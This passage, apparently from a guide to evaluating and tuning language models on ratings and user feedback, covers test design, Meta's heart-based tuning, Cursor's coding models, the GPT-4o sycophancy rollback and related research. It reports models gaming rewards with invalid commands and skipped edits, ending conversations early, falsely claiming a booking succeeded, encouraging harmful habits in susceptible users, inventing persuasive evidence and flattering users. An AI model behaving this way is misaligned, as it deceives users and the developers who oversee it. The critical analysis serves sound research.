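A smaller test is likely to miss a real gain and exaggerates any gain it finds. With 200 people per version, a measured difference is significant only if it exceeds about 9.5 points. If the true gain is 5 points, every significant improvement will look at least about 1.9 times as large as it is. This is the same problem as the lucky winner, except that results are selected for passing the significance threshold.

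Asking each person to rate more outputs helps less than asking more people, because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. If each person rates m outputs and the correlation between their ratings is ρ, the ratings are worth as much as

(number of ratings)/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 147 people who rate 10 outputs each provide 1,470 ratings, but these are worth only 525 independent ratings. The developer would need about 410 such people per version.

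A test can need fewer participants if each person sees both versions. To detect a true split of 55 to 45 among people with a preference, again at the 5% level and with 80% power, the developer needs about 780 people who choose a side. If 30% of people have no preference, the developer must recruit about 1,120 in total. But this comparison measures preference rather than satisfaction. People may prefer the new version without being satisfied with it, or find both versions acceptable.

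### Checking what the objective left out

A model can pass a well-run test even if it has become worse in ways raters can't see. The developer should therefore set limits on likely side effects before the test and measure those effects separately.

Accuracy is the most obvious thing to check in models that give information. Specialists can compare a random sample of answers from each version with reliable sources. The sample must be large enough to support a claim that accuracy hasn't fallen. If each version makes errors in 5% of 500 answers, the new version's true error rate could still be about 2.3 points higher than the original's. Ruling out a 2-point rise with 80% power, using a one-sided 5% test, would require about 1,470 answers from each version, as many as there are people in the main test.

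Ratings of single outputs don't reveal diversity, so it needs a separate check. The developer can generate 20 outputs for the same prompt with each version of the model, then measure how much the outputs in each set differ from one another, or show people each set on one screen.

Rare failures are easy to miss. If 300 outputs contain no dangerous advice, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 cases in a million uses. Prompts designed to provoke such failures are more informative than a larger random sample, but they don't show how often the failures occur in normal use.

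Results for important groups of users are less precise than the overall result. If a group makes up a fifth of the people in the main test, it contributes about 294 people per version. That is enough to detect a fall of about 11 points in satisfaction with 80% power, but not a fall of 5 points.

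## Optimising for live users' reactions, and when satisfaction misleads

Users of a live product give far more feedback than hired raters can, at almost no cost, whenever they click a thumbs-up button, accept a suggestion or come back the next day. They are also the people the developer wants to satisfy, which hired raters often aren't. But users' reactions reflect what they thought of an answer and can't show whether it helped them.

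### What each reaction measures

| Signal | What it records | Who supplies it | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A user's opinion of one answer on reading it | The few users who bother to click | Delighted and annoyed users click more than others |
| Acceptance | Whether a user took a suggestion | Everyone who sees one | People accept suggestions that they later correct or delete |
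| Click | Whether something looked interesting | Everyone who sees the link | It comes before the user has seen what is behind the link |
| Reuse | Whether a user kept or copied the output | Users whose later work the developer can observe | Users keep errors they haven't noticed |
| Retention | Whether a user came back after days or weeks | All users, including those who leave | Habit, price and a lack of alternatives also bring people back |

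Because users choose whether to give feedback, a score can change even when satisfaction stays the same. Suppose that 60% of a chatbot's users are satisfied, that satisfied users click thumbs-up on 2% of answers, and that dissatisfied users click thumbs-down on 4%. Out of 10,000 answers, the developer receives 120 thumbs-up and 160 thumbs-down, so 43% of the feedback is positive. If a warmer tone then makes satisfied users click 3% of the time, the positive share rises to 53%, although the share of satisfied users is still 60%. Asking a random sample of users for a rating reduces this problem, as long as most of them answer.

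Satisfaction signals can also mislead because of when they are recorded. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open coding assistant that reports a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press the Tab key within 10 seconds. Under this rule, a programmer who takes 15 seconds to check a long suggestion counts as rejecting it, and one who accepts after two seconds but deletes the code a minute later counts as satisfied. A search guided by this signal may favour short suggestions because people can check them quickly.

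Slower signals, such as retention, track lasting satisfaction more closely but are harder to use. If measuring retention takes two weeks per candidate, testing 50 candidates one after another takes almost two years. Retention also reflects everything a user saw in that time, so the developer can't tell which answers made them return.

### Heart reactions in Meta's chatbot

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tuned a language model to receive more of these hearts. The researchers chose hearts because their meaning is clear, there are enough of them, and people who give them are more likely to keep using the chatbot. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active one to two weeks later. The same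 difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds.

This link doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay, since people who already like the chatbot may both give hearts and return. Even if it did, the effect would be tiny. About 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so a 28% increase adds 0.028 percentage points, which at the measured rate would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%.

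The team trained a rating predictor on a million messages, including 100,000 with hearts. Before using it for tuning, they tested it on 10 earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them tuned directly for hearts. Its average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta had measured among live users.

They then tuned a model with 70 billion parameters using this predictor and two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both fitted to hired raters' judgements. Three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. In a live test, each answered at least a million prompts:

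| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Predicted helpfulness | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in the safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The moderate version's gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 19%. That interval assumes that messages are independent. If messages from the same person resemble each other enough to raise the variance by 17%, this gain is no longer significant at the 5% level.

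Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but only differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful. If the scores match people's choices, the aggressive version's loss of 0.25 means people would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time.

Both tuned versions were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still typing. In the original data, users often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one.

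This differs from over-optimising a faulty predictor, because the predictor still forecast hearts reasonably well. It predicted that the rate of hearts would rise by 18% and 33%, both within the margin of error of the real increases. But hearts had become a worse indicator of whether people wanted the conversation to end.

The gains were largest in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, where hearts were already most common. The predictor was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal. Han and colleagues concluded that the predictor was likely to be useful only for tone and style.

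### Accepted suggestions at Cursor

Acceptance is a better signal when users can quickly see whether the output works. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests code as a programmer types. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) explains how the company tuned Tab's model on programmers' responses. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. The model can also make no suggestion.

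In the post's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns an average of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets more reward by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. In general, a reward of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one sets the threshold at t. Cursor's real reward also accounts for a suggestion's length, which matters because a model rewarded only for its acceptance rate could suggest only trivial completions.

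Cursor used a policy gradient, which needs responses to the latest version of the model. Releasing each version and collecting data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. The final model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. If programmers had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new one would make 79, and they would accept about 25 and reject 54 instead of 75. Almost all of the improvement came from removing unwanted suggestions. That helps programmers concentrate, but it doesn't show that the suggestions themselves became more useful. The post also doesn't report whether programmers worked faster or produced better code.

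Cursor's post *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described a similar process for Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. The signals came from later in the work and included whether an edit stayed in the programmer's code and whether the next message expressed dissatisfaction. The company could release a new version every five hours. In a live comparison, edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%. The post gives no margins of error. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in complaints.

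Composer exploited mistakes in the reward twice. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so those examples carried no penalty. If a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding, a valid attempt scores −0.6 on average, while an invalid command avoids that expected loss. Composer started issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor counted them as failures.

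The second problem arose because part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, so it made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in live use than in simulation, because people trying to get work done complain. This is plausible for code, where a bad edit often causes an error within minutes, but less so for a chatbot that gives reassurance, because users may never find out that the reassurance was misplaced.

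### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

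OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes what happened before the release. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Results from OpenAI's automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and users in a small live comparison seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no release test that measured it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

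OpenAI is much less certain about the cause. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have caused the sycophancy. It believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of past conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

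OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said more definitely that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither post reports a test in which OpenAI retrained the model without the thumbs reward. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a live comparison can miss a harmful change, but only weak evidence that the thumbs data caused the change. A larger comparison would not have helped, because it would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the update.

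OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, invite volunteers to try models early, and block a release over behaviour problems even if live comparisons looked good. It also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but didn't explain how it would measure this.

These deployments show that a rising score can mislead in several ways:

- The signal doesn't match users' satisfaction, as when people receive a cheerful goodbye in the middle of a conversation.
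- Users are satisfied at the time but regret it later, as when they buy a product that turns out to lack a feature they need.
- Users stay satisfied although the answer harms them or somebody else, as when they never discover that it was false.

Each problem needs a different remedy.

### When the signal doesn't match satisfaction

If one signal is easy to exploit, the developer can add others that are unlikely to fail in the same way. Meta's results partly support this. When hearts had a weight of 0.1, helpfulness fell only slightly and the team saw no repeated goodbyes. But the share of messages containing "bye" almost tripled, so the helpfulness and safety objectives limited the problem without preventing it.

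One reason may be that Meta applied each predictor to a separate set of prompts. An answer that scored well for hearts didn't also have to be helpful. Even if one formula combines both scores for every answer, a high score on one objective can make up for a low score on the other. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and hearts 0.3:

| | Helpfulness | Hearts | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
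| Useful answer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| Cheerful goodbye | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.72 |

The goodbye wins on the combined score. If the developer first rejects any answer with a helpfulness score below 0.8, the useful answer wins. Han and colleagues suggest a rule of this kind but leave it for future work.

Correcting how a signal is recorded can also help. Cursor started counting broken commands as failures and reports that this fixed the problem, but it publishes no figures. Such corrections depend on someone noticing what the model is exploiting.

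### When satisfaction fades

People often rate advice before they know how it turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether later ratings make a better objective. They used a language model as the judge and tuned two copies of a shopping assistant on its ratings. For one copy, the judge gave its ratings straight after the conversation. For the other, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether a television had the required resolution.

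The delay helps because an assistant's false claims can raise a buyer's expectations without improving the product. Even an imperfect simulation of the outcome can remove the incentive to mislead, as long as the simulator doesn't see the assistant's claims.

The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with one assistant or the other. Participants had a requirement to meet, could ask about features and price, and decided whether to buy. They rated the assistant from 1 to 5, learned whether the product met the requirement if they had bought one, and rated the assistant again:

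| | Tuned on immediate ratings | Tuned on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one at the lowest price. On average, people who used the first assistant would have done better to buy nothing. Their immediate ratings were still 0.05 higher than the other group's, but with about 100 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant.

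This is the clearest evidence for delayed ratings, because real people took part and the difference was large. But the purchases were not real, the test covered only 10 shopping scenarios, and participants learned the outcome within the same session. In a real product, the delay might last weeks, and dissatisfied users may leave before anyone asks them for a rating. The developer should therefore decide whom to ask later when the model first answers, and count those who don't reply.

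### Wrong answers that persuade people

Waiting doesn't help if users never learn that an answer was wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether tuning on human judgements makes such errors harder to notice. They started with two models trained on examples in the usual way. One answered questions about a long text and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs.

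They tuned two copies of the first model, one with a predictor fitted to judgements of similar arguments and one with a predictor fitted to choices from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a predictor, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because their evaluators usually checked programs with a few simple tests.

People then judged answers to 250 questions of each kind. They had three minutes for an answer about a text and 10 minutes for a program, and earned more when they were right. Tuning barely changed how often the models were correct, but people approved more of their answers:

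| Task | Increase in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers approved before tuning | Wrong answers approved after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text questions, argument predictor | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Text questions, Chatbot Arena predictor | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The tuned models argued more consistently for wrong answers to text questions and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs passed the evaluators' own tests more often and were harder to read. Evaluators spent about as much time as before, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

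The time limits may have made people easier to mislead. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes. But chatbot users often spend even less time checking answers, so the limit may still be realistic.

The natural remedy is to check the facts before rating the answer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This is good evidence for checking answers to questions with known solutions, but weaker evidence for advice or opinion, where there may be no fact to check.

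### Flattery and manipulation that users reward

In two experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers. As the title indicates, these answers also made people less inclined to act for the good of others and more dependent on the model. The people affected by a user's behaviour, such as a partner or colleague, don't rate the answer.

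Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) looked for related problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. An automated tool flagged conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these problems still had higher than average thumbs-up rates. This comparison used a separate set of conversations with user feedback, so it leaves out the many people who never click. People who discuss their relationships may also click thumbs-up more readily than programmers do, whatever the model tells them. The result shows that approval and risk can occur together, not that people approved because of the risk.

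In a few cases, there was evidence that users had already been harmed. Some sent personal messages that Claude had written and regretted it soon afterwards. Others adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most of these users continued to believe them. Delayed ratings could reveal the regret about messages but would probably miss the belief in conspiracy theories.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how tuning could increase such behaviour in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used language models to simulate users and repeatedly tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In one setting, the model couldn't complete a booking because of an error the user couldn't see. Users gave poor feedback when they heard about the error, so the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded.

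In another setting, simulated users sought support for harmful habits such as drug use. Most rewarded good advice, but a small group rewarded encouragement. Even when that group was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their habits, while still giving the others appropriate advice.

Such behaviour is hard to find. A random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of users. Separate satisfaction scores for each group, which can reveal a dissatisfied minority, would not help either, because the people the model harms give it positive feedback. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference between the original model and the one tuned when 2% of users were susceptible.

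The experiment doesn't show how often this happens with real users, because the researchers designed some simulated users to reward harmful answers. They argue that the result matters as long as a small share of real users behave similarly. Like Wen and colleagues, they used models that are small and old by current standards, so the exact rates are a poor guide to today's products. The incentive for harmful behaviour remains wherever a model can identify the people who will reward it.

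### Fixed limits on accuracy and safety

Because approval can't reveal these harms, the developer needs limits on false and unsafe answers that hold however much users approve. Meta instead gave safety a weight, and unsafe answers became more common in both tuned versions. If those increases were not due to chance, a rule against any increase would have excluded both versions.

A limit protects only against the behaviour it measures. OpenAI had safety tests that could block a release, but none measured sycophancy. The expert testers noticed something wrong without a specific test, which is a reason to let experienced people stop a release even if they can't measure the problem.

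Safety measures applied during tuning don't reliably prevent harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the feedback. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only a little, although the model's scores on standard safety tests improved. They also used another language model to remove conversations it judged harmful. This stopped false claims about bookings, but the tuned model then started talking users out of booking.

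The researchers recommend inspecting outputs from the same kinds of conversation used for tuning, because general tests may lack the cues that trigger bad behaviour. An accuracy check should therefore include extra samples from conversations where users seem unusually dependent or distressed. No study described here has tested whether such limits protect real users over time.

### Whether a flawed measure can still help

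A developer can accept all these criticisms and still argue that users' reactions are better than nothing. The training loss contains no information about whether a suggestion interrupts somebody's work, and OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. An imperfect signal can improve a model as long as it tends to favour changes that benefit users.

Suppose that both the measured reaction and the true benefit of possible changes follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is r. If a developer picks a change that scores k standard deviations above average on the reaction, its benefit is on average

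r · k

standard deviations above average. With r = 0.3, the best of 50 changes (k = 2.25) is about 0.7 standard deviations more beneficial than a typical one. That may be a large gain even though the signal explains only 9% of the variation in benefit. If r is −0.3, the same search makes the model worse by the same amount.

The reply is strongest for products like Tab, where people can quickly judge whether a suggestion is useful. Meta's researchers also found that hearts and helpfulness generally rose together. But hearts and safety tended to move in opposite directions, so r can be positive for one user need and negative for another.

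Optimising for satisfaction can also bring no benefit, or do harm, where people can't check an answer. Wen and colleagues took models trained only on ordinary losses and tuned them on human approval. The tuned models were no more accurate and their mistakes were harder to detect, so they were worse than the original models. In the simulated shopping conversations, tuning on immediate ratings steadily reduced the benefit to buyers, even as the ratings rose.

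A developer can find out which case applies by comparing the retrofitted model with the original on a measure that the search didn't use. This could be the share of purchases that customers keep after a month for a shopping assistant, or the share of answers that doctors judge correct for a medical chatbot. If the retrofitted model also scores better on that measure, users are better off with it, even though the signal used to tune it was flawed.
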